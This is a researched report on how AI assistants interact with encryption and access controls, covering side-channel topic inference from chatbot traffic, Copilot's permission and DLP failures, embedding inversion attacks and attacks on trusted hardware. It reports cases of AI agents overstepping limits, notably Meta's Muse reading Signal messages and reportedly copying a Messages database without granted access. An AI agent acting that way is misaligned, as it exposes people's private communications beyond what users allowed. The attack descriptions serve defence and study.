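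These discoveries make software safer only for companies that install the fixes. Attackers can learn where a flaw was from the published fix, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into working attacks before most users have updated. Companies therefore have less time to patch than before. They also need to know which of their products contain a copy of the affected library, because updating the main servers won't fix the copy inside a backup program.

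### Inferring a topic from encrypted traffic

TLS hides the content of a message from a network eavesdropper, but not its size or timing. Many chatbots send their answers in small pieces as they write them, usually one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Encryption adds a fixed amount to the length of each piece, so a longer token makes a larger packet.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers imagined an observer such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They asked 28 language models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 phrasings of the question and repeating each 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using only packet sizes and timings, and tested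 them on 20 phrasings excluded from training.

McDonald and Bar Or's main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100%. They write that 17 of the 28 models gave scores above 98%, but their results table lists only 12.

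Real eavesdroppers would face far more irrelevant traffic, so the researchers estimated how the classifier would perform with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that it could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is shaky because the experiment used at most 11,716 unrelated questions for each model, barely enough to distinguish an error rate of one in 10,000 from zero. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unrelated conversations, it would raise about five false alarms for every conversation it correctly found. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, though they also point out that an attacker could collect more training data or watch the same person over several conversations.

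Even a perfect classifier of this kind reveals only whether a conversation matches a topic the observer trained it to detect. It doesn't recover the text. For example, a competitor might learn that a company's lawyers were asking a chatbot about bankruptcy, but not what they asked.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had made fixes by August, Mistral followed in September, and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft added padding, random extra text that disguises the length of each piece. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers judged that this probably removed the practical risk from current techniques, but with a score still that high, better techniques might work.

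Providers can also send several tokens together. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, although one OpenAI model's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets gave moderate protection and doubled or tripled the traffic.

A company that uses a chatbot over the internet can ask its provider which of these protections it applies. The company can often turn off piece-by-piece delivery for an agent that works in the background, since nobody is watching the words appear. An observer would then see little more than the total length of each answer and how long it took.

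## What an assistant can read with an employee's permissions

An AI office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's files and mail with that employee's permissions, so it usually receives the content already decrypted. Copilot works inside Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Outlook mail, Teams chat, SharePoint (shared document sites) and OneDrive (each employee's own file storage).

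### How the assistant finds a file

The assistant searches an index prepared in advance, because reading every file for each question would take far too long. Microsoft describes Copilot's index as both lexical and semantic. The lexical part matches words, while the semantic part uses embeddings to place texts with similar meanings close together. If an employee looks for a colleague's email praising a supplier's design work, the semantic part can also find messages containing "elated" or "amazed".

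Microsoft automatically creates one semantic index of the whole company's text-based SharePoint files and another of each user's mailbox and working documents. Administrators can't turn semantic indexing off.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks what the company agreed with a supplier about late deliveries:

1. The manager's application sends the question to Copilot.
2. Copilot searches the index and retrieves relevant passages, but only from items the manager is allowed to open.
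3. Copilot adds these passages to the question and sends both to the language model, which receives them in its context window.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. Copilot consults the company's data again to process the answer, then returns it to the application.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The permission check in step 2 is the main safeguard, because the model can't repeat a passage it never received.

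Companies that build their own assistants have to reproduce this check. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that copies each document's list of permitted users and groups into the index, so that a search returns only passages the person asking is allowed to read. The paper warns against retrieving everything and filtering afterwards, because the application would already have received the forbidden text. It also warns against the common shortcut of letting the indexing program read every SharePoint site in the company.

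Copied permissions can go out of date. If a manager withdraws an employee's access to a document, the employee may still get its content from the index until the next update. More frequent updates shorten this delay, and the engineers' customer accepted a limited one.

An assistant's answer in a shared conversation can also expose data to readers who lack permission to see it. Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Teams, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of the other members. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent could therefore summarise a document that some members can't open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off.

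### Old sharing mistakes become easier to exploit

Checking permissions helps only if the permissions are right, and in many companies employees can open far more than anyone intended. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can read a library of board papers because somebody added a project group to it three years ago. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, every permission check works correctly and Copilot summarises the board papers.

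The analyst could always have opened those papers, but would have had to find them first. An employee with access to 50,000 files would need more than 100 working days to look through them at one a minute. An indexed search takes seconds and can find files the employee didn't know existed.

In John (2026), *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that the effort involved would deter curious people, but agents don't get tired. He also says Zenity has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gives no figures, and Zenity sells products for monitoring agents. Microsoft has a commercial reason to play the problem down, yet it too calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

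The direct remedy is to correct the permissions, but this can take a long time in a company with thousands of sites. Microsoft offers reports that identify sites likely to be overshared, and a temporary setting that limits Copilot and company-wide search to a chosen list of sites. Another setting, Restricted Content Discovery, hides selected sites from both. This makes the files on those sites harder to find, but employees who already had access can still visit the sites and open the files.

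According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Revamps Purview Retention Policies for Copilot*, Microsoft is tightening the setting that hides files on protected sites because recently accessed ones could still appear.

### Which kinds of encryption keep Copilot out

Companies can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a document or email. Some labels also encrypt the item and attach usage rights, which Microsoft's Azure Rights Management service enforces. The VIEW right lets a person open the item, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy text from it. Copilot can summarise the content only if the user has both rights. An "Encrypt-Only" email grants its recipients EXTRACT, but a "Do Not Forward" email doesn't, so Copilot can't summarise it for them.

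The table combines these rules with Microsoft's rules for other kinds of encryption. It assumes that the user is allowed to open the item.

| Protection | Can Copilot use the content when the item is closed? | And when the user has it open? | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based encryption with VIEW and EXTRACT | Yes | Yes | Microsoft's service, for users with the necessary rights |
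| Rights-based encryption with VIEW alone | No, but it can return a link | No, with exceptions | Microsoft's service, for users with the necessary rights |
| Customer Key | Yes | Yes | Microsoft's services, using a root key that the customer controls |
| Double Key Encryption | No | No | Only a user whose software can use both Microsoft's key and the customer's |
| S/MIME email | No | No | People with the right private key, normally the recipients |
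| Password-protected file | No | Yes, in the same application | Anyone with the password |

With Customer Key, the customer controls the root key but lets Microsoft's services use it, so search, legal review and Copilot continue to work. Microsoft also creates the semantic index automatically for companies that use this option.

Double Key Encryption requires two keys, one in Microsoft's cloud and one in a key service that the customer operates, so Microsoft can't decrypt the stored file alone. S/MIME, a standard for encrypted email, normally encrypts a message so that only a recipient's private key can decrypt it. Similarly, Copilot can't read a password-protected file because it doesn't have the password.

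Encrypted files become readable when an employee opens them. Copilot can use an open password-protected document because the application has already decrypted it. A document under Double Key Encryption is also readable on the employee's computer once it is open, but Microsoft makes Copilot unavailable there. Copilot can't read the stored copy because it lacks a key, but only a software rule stops it from reading the open document. Another company's agent that can read the employee's screen might not follow that rule.

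Microsoft also lists cases where Copilot can use content without the EXTRACT right. Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted content from the active tab, unless the company has set up data loss prevention in Edge. Copilot Chat, the version that answers questions across company data, can return content that somebody encrypted separately from its label. Bertram is therefore too confident when he writes that a label without EXTRACT blocks summaries everywhere.

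When an employee encrypts an item, Copilot can still return its content to them, because the person who encrypts an item always has every usage right. If employees choose the permissions themselves when they apply a label, Copilot generally can't read the file while it is closed, but it can once a user with the EXTRACT right opens it.

### Google's client-side encryption and Gemini

Google Workspace offers client-side encryption for files, mail, calendar descriptions and video meetings. The user's browser encrypts the file contents with an external key. According to Thales' *Google Workspace CSE Resources*, Google's servers cannot access this key. Customers can use a partner's key service or build their own.

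Google's servers have only ciphertext, so Gemini, Google's AI assistant, should be unable to read the contents of these files in storage. This is an inference from where the key is kept. AODocs, which sells document management software for Google Drive, confirms that neither Drive nor its own product can access the encrypted content. File titles and Drive labels remain unencrypted, so a title such as "Plan to close the Leeds office" could still reveal a lot.

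Google's client-side encryption resembles Microsoft's Double Key Encryption, because in both the provider can't decrypt the stored file alone. Microsoft's Customer Key is much weaker against an assistant because Microsoft's services can use the key.

Google has the same difficulty with open files. Google's *Client-side encryption user experience overview* mentions Gemini only as an example of an AI model that might capture decrypted content from a screen. On iPhones and iPads, the Drive viewer hides this content during screen recording or when the user switches apps. The overview also warns that if someone decrypts a file into a folder that synchronises with Drive, Drive will store a readable copy, which the key no longer protects from Google's services.

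### The Copilot fault of early 2026

If a company wants employees to be able to copy text from a confidential document but doesn't want Copilot to process it, it can set up a data loss prevention (DLP) rule in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. The rule bars Copilot from using content with a particular label, whether or not the label encrypts it. Employees can still open the document, and Copilot can still give them a link to it.

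In early 2026, this safeguard failed for some email. Copilot Chat summarised messages labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where a company had a DLP rule against it. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and blamed a "code issue". By 10 February it was rolling out a fix.

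The article then describes a test of the rule using a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot found the message but withheld its content. The fix had already reached the company account used for the test, so the result shows that the rule worked after the fix but doesn't explain how it had failed.

TechInformed found that public copies of the incident record don't give the number of companies or emails affected, or the date the defect appeared. The defect may have been there before anyone noticed it on 21 January.

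In *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Knutsson quotes Microsoft's response: "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." Microsoft said the users had written the affected messages themselves. It added that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, though Copilot had not behaved as intended.

Critics object that the data loss prevention (DLP) rule was supposed to stop Copilot, not the user. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* calls the fault in effect a DLP bypass. Office 365 for IT Pros accepts that exposing drafts may matter less because they are personal to the user, but says that "a policy is a policy". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the messages presumably included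 whole threads, including other people's replies.

Microsoft's main claim is plausible, since people can already read their own sent mail and drafts, and would normally have received the replies in a thread. But the critics' objection still stands, because a company may forbid AI processing to keep summaries of legal advice out of chat records and new documents, whoever requests them. It is also hard to see how the data protection policies "remained intact" when one of them had no effect in two folders.

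Copilot's servers could obtain the messages in readable form, and only a correct check of the label would have stopped Copilot from using them. If the messages had been encrypted with S/MIME, the same coding error would have given Copilot ciphertext, because the service wouldn't have had the key.

These rules also have gaps when they work as designed. Microsoft says a DLP rule can't stop Channel Agent from summarising labelled files. *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) found that a version Microsoft was testing for Office applications blocked chat in the web version of Word but not always on the desktop. Another setting turns Copilot off for labelled files in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but leaves the same content available in Teams and Copilot Chat.

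A rule that looks for labels also misses unlabelled sensitive files. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to address part of this problem in January 2027. The new control would exclude unlabelled files and emails from its Cowork agent's answers if Purview had already classified them as sensitive.

### Copies in indexes, summaries and chat records

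In Microsoft 365, the data derived from a protected file includes search indexes, Copilot's answers, and any documents an employee creates from those answers. Microsoft says that when an employee uses Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook to create something from a labelled file, the new item inherits the file's label and protection settings. If there are several source files, the new item takes the highest-priority label. Copilot doesn't add the text if it can't apply the inherited label, for example because the employee lacks permission to change the label on the destination document.

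An employee can replace an inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't make labels mandatory. New items don't inherit a source file's password, or encryption that somebody applied without a label. Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. An agent that keeps its own memory needs a similar inheritance rule for its notes.

Data derived from a document can also outlast it. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in the user's mailbox so that a company can search them for an investigation or lawsuit. The company can keep copies of these conversations after users delete them, and can set a date for deleting the conversations. It can also keep the exact version of a file that Copilot linked to, even after somebody edits or deletes the original. An employee who deletes a document may wrongly assume that its contents are gone.

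Embeddings are less obviously a copy because they look like meaningless lists of numbers, but an attacker can sometimes turn them back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They assumed that the attacker had stolen the embeddings, knew which model produced them, and could run that model on other texts.

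Write *e* for the stolen embedding, *x* for the unknown text and φ for the embedding model, so that *e* = φ(*x*). The attack then works in three steps:

1. A language model trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess at the text, *x*₀.
2. The attacker computes φ(*x*₀) and compares it with *e*.
3. A second trained model uses the difference to improve the guess. The attacker repeats the comparison and correction up to five times, stopping early if the guesses no longer get closer to *e*.

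Elaasar and Lopes tried this on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the share they recovered exactly in two of the categories, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
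| GTR-base, the older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records. Many may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. The researchers trained the attack only once for each embedding model, so another run could give somewhat different figures. Short pieces of computer code were harder to recover than prose.

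The results show that a company shouldn't treat embeddings as anonymous, but they don't establish that a thief could reconstruct a whole archive. A text of 60 to 80 characters is about one short sentence, while a search index often stores an embedding for a paragraph or more. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often the attack recovers names or amounts, which may be the most sensitive details. An inexact reconstruction could identify a contract's subject but give the wrong price.

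They adapted their method from a 2023 study, which recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its strongest setting. That study used different texts and settings, so the lower 2026 figures don't mean newer embeddings are safer.

The attacker also needs some knowledge of the system. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that such attacks often assume a known embedding model or a large set of leaked texts with their embeddings. It presents a way for an outsider to identify the model a search system uses. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a research review, describes newer attacks that need only a few leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the model's name secret is therefore weak protection.

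Some proposed defences are weak as well. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number *s*, turning *e* into *se*. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by dividing the result by its length. For any positive *s*,

*se* / |*se*| = *e* / |*e*|

The secret number cancels out, leaving the embedding's direction, which is what the attack needs. Adding random noise is more promising because the attacker can't remove it by division, but the noise can also make search results less accurate.

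For most companies, the practical approach is to guard the index as carefully as the documents. Microsoft keeps Copilot's company-wide index in an isolated container for each customer, so a thief would first have to get into that container. A company that sets up its own database of embeddings has to arrange equivalent protection, including encrypting the database at rest and allowing only a few accounts to read it.

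### What companies lose by excluding the assistant

The more thoroughly a company hides a file from an assistant, the more other functions its employees lose. A DLP rule disrupts employees the least, since it affects only what Copilot does with the content, but it requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Withholding the EXTRACT right stops both people and Copilot from copying text. Removing a SharePoint site from the semantic index also removes it from ordinary search, because Microsoft doesn't let administrators exclude a site from only one of the two.

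When a company withholds a key from Microsoft by using Double Key Encryption, no Microsoft 365 service can read the stored data, according to Practical 365's *Some Information Security Considerations to Note Before Deployment Begins*. Copilot can't summarise it, and compliance staff can't use Microsoft's tools to search its contents. The company also has to keep its own key service running, or employees may be unable to open the files.

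Google's client-side encryption has similar drawbacks. For example, employees can't delegate an encrypted mailbox to an assistant. Google's *Client-side encryption FAQ* says that Vault, its tool for legal and compliance review, can retain and export encrypted files and search for them by metadata such as title and owner. If a lawyer needs every document that mentions a disputed delivery, and some of the titles don't mention it, the lawyer may have to export a large set of files, decrypt them with a separate tool, and search the readable copies.

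A company could reasonably accept that work for a few hundred files about a planned merger. Losing search across its whole archive would affect employees every day, so the company will usually have to let the service decrypt most files and rely on accurate permissions.

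## AI assistants and end-to-end encrypted messages

Companies often use Signal or WhatsApp for conversations that even the messaging service shouldn't read. End-to-end encryption stops the service from reading them, but the messages are readable on the participants' devices, which may also run an AI assistant. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that the operating system controls notifications, screenshots, accessibility functions and files. An assistant with permission to use these can read a message without obtaining a decryption key.

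No encryption method could prevent this, because anyone who can read a message can show it to someone else. Knodel and colleagues compare an encrypted message to a letter in secret code, which the recipient can decode and pass around. They add that the recipient of a letter has to choose to share it, whereas a software company can set up people's devices to send out readable copies automatically.

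### Five routes to the messages

| Where the assistant is | Who can get readable messages | Can the other participants tell? |
|---|---|---|
| In the messaging app | The app's owner, unless the processing stays on the phone or in isolated hardware | Yes, if someone calls the assistant in the chat; often not, if someone privately requests a summary |
| In the operating system | The device maker and any company whose model it uses, with the same exception | No |
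| In a program that reads the screen or notifications | The program's developer, if it sends the text to a server | No |
| On an extra device linked to someone's account | Whoever runs that device or breaks into it | Usually not |
| In the group, as a member | Whoever runs the assistant | Yes, but they may not know where it sends the text |

In early 2025, WhatsApp users could reach Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, through the search bar, in a separate chat, or by typing its name in a conversation with other people. In those conversations, it could read only the messages that mentioned it and any direct replies to them. Knodel and colleagues found that Meta could use queries to the assistant for training and gave users no way to opt out.

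NCC Group (2025), a security company that assessed WhatsApp's summary feature for Meta, describes how a user's phone sends a batch of messages to a language model that Meta operates, which returns a summary. The batch can include messages from people who don't know that anyone asked for it. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says users can keep messages in sensitive chats out of AI features with a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy.

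Assistants built into the operating system can work across many apps. For example, Apple Intelligence can summarise a long iMessage conversation. If another app's developer has added support for Apple's assistant, the assistant has access to that app by default until the user turns access off. On Android, Google's Gemini can send WhatsApp messages for a user. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google stores these interactions for 72 hours even when the user has turned off Gemini's activity history.

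A program that reads the screen can read messages without being given access by the messaging app. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature, takes screenshots as a person works and makes them searchable. Signal can delete a disappearing message from its own storage but not an image of it saved by another program.

Meta's Muse, an AI agent launched in September 2026, is the best-documented case. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* describes a Meta employee whose agent reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. She said she had not given it access to other apps. Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android, Muse read the text of Signal messages in notifications. On a Mac, it opened Signal through accessibility functions, took screenshots and extracted the text. An iPhone blocked equivalent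 requests, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*.

Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. This is consistent with the tests, in which Muse used permissions granted during its initial setup. Someone who lets an agent see notifications so that it can help with appointments may not realise that the permission also covers notifications from Signal.

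Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports a more serious but less certain claim about Muse. Journalist Jason Aten said he found it copying the database of Apple's Messages app on his Mac, and that it had reached row 187,462. He said he had never granted the disk access that this should require, and nobody has established how Muse got it.

Messaging apps let people read the same account on a phone and a laptop. In the extra-device route, an agent takes the place of the laptop. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found installations of Clawdbot, an open-source agent, linked to Signal accounts. According to SoylentNews' *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, one operator had left the linking credentials in a control panel that anyone on the internet could open. A stranger who found the panel could have linked a device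 and read the account's messages.

When an agent joins a group under its own account, the other members' devices encrypt messages for it as they would for a human recipient. Knodel and colleagues define a third party as anyone who is neither the sender nor an intended recipient. By that definition, an agent that every member has accepted probably doesn't breach the encryption, although its operator can read everything the group sends it.

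Whichever route an assistant takes, it exposes other people's messages as well as its user's. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* says privacy therefore depends on whether the other person will respect it. The risk grows with the size of the group. If each member independently has a probability *p* of running an assistant that sends messages elsewhere, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so is

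1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With ten members and a probability of 10% each, the chance is about 65%.

### Why a summary can breach the encryption

Knodel and colleagues ask whether AI processing is compatible with end-to-end encryption. Their argument starts from the formal guarantee that outsiders can't learn any function of a message's content. Summaries, translations, suggested replies and yes-or-no labels for whether a chat mentions a merger are all such functions. If a messaging company's server produces any of these in a form the company can read, the company has learned something the encryption was supposed to hide, even if it later deletes the original message.

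Popular encrypted apps already make exceptions. When someone sends a link, for instance, the app may contact an outside website to fetch a preview. Knodel and colleagues accept such "caveat features" if they involve strictly limited content and users can turn them off. They don't think an AI assistant qualifies, because it may process whole conversations. They admit that "strictly limited" has no exact threshold, so it is debatable whether a feature that reads one message at a time would qualify.

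Another objection is that people can already paste their messages into a chatbot. Knodel and colleagues reply that doing so is an individual choice, while a built-in feature makes disclosure routine and comes from the company that promised not to read the messages. This is a reasonable argument about what messaging companies owe their users. It matters less to an employer, because its contract terms are exposed just as much in both cases.

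They make four recommendations:

1. **Training.** Developers should not use end-to-end encrypted content to train a model that other people can query. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and even without copying, their answers depend on it.
2. **Processing.** Apps should process messages on the user's own device where possible. If the processing happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's requests.
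3. **Disclosure.** A provider should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation. A footnote doesn't count as a qualification.
4. **Consent.** Assistants should generally be off until a user turns them on. The choice should be clear and specific, take account of other people in a group, and come up again from time to time.

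The training recommendation has no exception for privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one item can influence a model. Write *D* and *D*′ for two sets of training data that differ by one message, and *M* for the training procedure. Differential privacy requires that, for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. End-to-end encryption would correspond to ε = 0, where *e*^ε is 1 and every result is equally likely with or without the message. The model would then learn nothing from the message, so there would be no reason to include it.

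Knodel and colleagues also rank apps by how fully they keep the guarantee. They put Signal and WhatsApp in the second of five categories, which allows only caveat features that users can turn off. Adding an assistant that breaks the guarantee would move an app to the third category if users could switch the assistant off everywhere, the fourth if they could do so only in particular chats, and the fifth, "No E2EE", if they couldn't do so at all. A company choosing a messaging app can check which of these options its settings offer.

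### Whittaker's case against system-wide agents

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argues that AI agents in the operating system undermine encrypted apps, however carefully those apps are written. Signal runs in the application layer, where it can't read a user's calendar or control the whole device, and other apps normally can't read its data. Computer Weekly's *AI for Good* reports her view that this separation lets Signal offer strong privacy to governments, journalists and aid workers.

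An agent is useful because it crosses the boundaries between apps. In Whittaker's example, an agent that books a restaurant needs the browser, the calendar, a payment card, the contacts list and the messages, so that it can ask friends when they are free. This access brings together data that the apps kept apart, which she calls breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system. In Bloomberg's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026), she says "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker can get everything by hijacking the agent.

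Signal president Meredith Whittaker expects the data an AI agent uses to leave the device. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has "profound" issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* reports a March 2025 talk in which she said that an agent's work is "almost certainly" happening on a cloud server. Her main remedy is a setting that lets app developers keep agents out altogether, according to Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.'s Privacy Threat* (2025). She also wants developers to build agents openly enough for researchers to examine them.

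Signal has since built a partial version of this block itself. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that Signal announced it would restrict screenshots on phones by default but let users lift the restriction. It had blocked Recall on Windows in 2025 but said it couldn't offer reliable protection on a Mac. Whittaker called the new measures incomplete. A screenshot block wouldn't by itself stop Muse from reading notifications on Android, as it did in the Reuters tests. Users can prevent this by setting Signal to hide message text in its notifications.

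Google defended Android's permissions, saying users must deliberately grant access to notifications. In a test version of macOS released on 16 November, Apple separated accessibility access from broader control of the device, but permissions users had already granted stayed in effect. An employer therefore can't assume that updating its Macs will withdraw an AI agent's existing access.

Apple and Meta also address the concern about cloud servers by processing some requests on the device and others in isolated hardware, where they say even their own staff can't read the data. If this works, it addresses Whittaker's point about where the data goes, but it doesn't limit what the agent can read on the device or what someone who misdirects the agent could make it do.

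The Muse tests support Whittaker's narrower claim that an app can't guarantee privacy when the operating system lets another program read its messages. Signal's encryption was still useful because it kept the messages from network eavesdroppers and Signal's own servers. The iPhone result also suggests that an operating system can restrict agents effectively.

### On-device models

An assistant can process a message in three main ways without giving a provider a readable copy.

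| Method | What leaves the device | Whom or what the user has to trust | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device model | Nothing | The makers of the device, its operating system and the app | Enough memory and computing power on the device | Less capable models; malicious software on the device |
| Trusted execution environment | Ciphertext, which isolated hardware decrypts | The chip makers, the authors of the isolated software, and whoever guards the machines | About 1–3% lower speed in a good set-up | Software errors, side channels and physical attacks |
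| Fully homomorphic encryption | Ciphertext, which stays encrypted throughout | The mathematics and the software on the user's device | About $5,000 a word, by an estimate from early 2025 | Far too slow and expensive for a language model |

Knodel and colleagues consider on-device processing the safest option because no outside server handles the messages. However, the model has to be small enough to fit on the device. When they wrote, Apple's main on-device model had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. At half a byte each, these take up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes.

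Apple Intelligence therefore handles some requests with a small model on the phone and sends those the model can't handle to Apple's isolated servers, called Private Cloud Compute. With the user's permission, it could also send some requests to ChatGPT. Software on the phone decides where each request goes, but Apple had not explained how. By the standards of Knodel and colleagues, only the local processing fully preserved end-to-end encryption. They also criticised Apple for turning the system on by default in early 2025.

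In June 2026, Apple announced a more capable assistant, Siri AI. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026) that it appears to combine Google's Gemini models with isolated processing from both Google and Apple. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends Siri AI over ChatGPT for reading messages and describes it as running "on-device using Apple's Private Cloud Compute". That wording is misleading, because Private Cloud Compute runs in data centres and complex requests leave the phone.

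### How isolated processing works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operating system does not have. Programs inside the environment work on plaintext, so they run much faster than programs that compute on encrypted data.

A user's device also needs evidence that it is talking to a genuine environment running the right program. When the program starts, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker vouches for. This is called remote attestation. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If both are correct, it sends its data.

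WhatsApp's version, Private Processing, adds measures that hide who is asking. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) describes the path of a request, and the audits by NCC Group and Trail of Bits fill in some details:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp.
2. It connects to Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
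3. It checks the attestation and opens an encrypted session with the trusted execution environment.
4. It sends the messages under a short-lived key, so that only the phone and the environment can decrypt them.
5. The model in the environment produces the summary for the phone.

Another company, Cloudflare, keeps a log of the approved software, which makes it harder for Meta to substitute a different program unnoticed. Apple publishes each version of its Private Cloud Compute software in a log that nobody can alter undetected. The company also deletes a user's data from the server after sending the answer, and X-rays the machines during assembly to check for tampering.

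The isolation slows language models only slightly if engineers set it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running with and without it on one machine with eight Nvidia processors. A good configuration lost about 1–3% of its speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. Much of the loss came from encrypting each instruction to the graphics processor, which added about 12 microseconds per instruction. In a simplified test, each step was 2.41 times slower with 181 instructions sent separately and 1.04 times slower with them bundled. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared identical set-ups and published their methods. They did not test whether the isolation resists attack.

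### Attacks on trusted hardware

Errors in the surrounding software can defeat the isolation even when the chip works. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Private Processing before its launch. The security company found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Several would have allowed an attacker to pass the attestation check and still read messages:

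- The system loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run additional code that the fingerprint didn't cover.
- The fingerprint also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. False entries could have given an attacker access to protected memory.
- The system believed the processor's own report of its security updates. A compromised processor could have claimed to be up to date.
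- The attestation had no proof of freshness. Someone who broke into one environment could have copied its attestation and keys, and used them to impersonate it indefinitely.

Meta made the system check the settings and hardware tables, read the update level from a certificate signed by AMD, and tie each attestation to a single connection. The company fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and chose not to address the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as minor or informational. The auditors concluded that isolated hardware can support private AI features, but only if developers get hundreds of details right.

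Researchers have also attacked the hardware directly. In 2025, two attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM used a device placed between the processor and its memory to capture the traffic, but they worked only with an older type of memory, DDR4. That October, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, which works with the current type, DDR5. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD's trusted execution environments. These included attestation keys, which let them run unprotected AI workloads that still passed Nvidia's security check.

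The attack exploited the way these chips encrypt memory. According to SC Media, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees the same ciphertext twice at that address therefore knows that the data was the same. Good message encryption avoids this leak by adding a fresh random value each time.

AMD had already added a defence called ciphertext hiding, which stops the software that manages the machine from seeing encrypted memory. TEE.fail got around it by reading the memory's electrical connections instead. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk.

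Neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem. Both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, a limit that *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, also states. An attacker needs access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), must also compromise its operating system. These conditions rule out most outside hackers but are much less of an obstacle to the company that runs the data centre, which the isolation is supposed to keep out.

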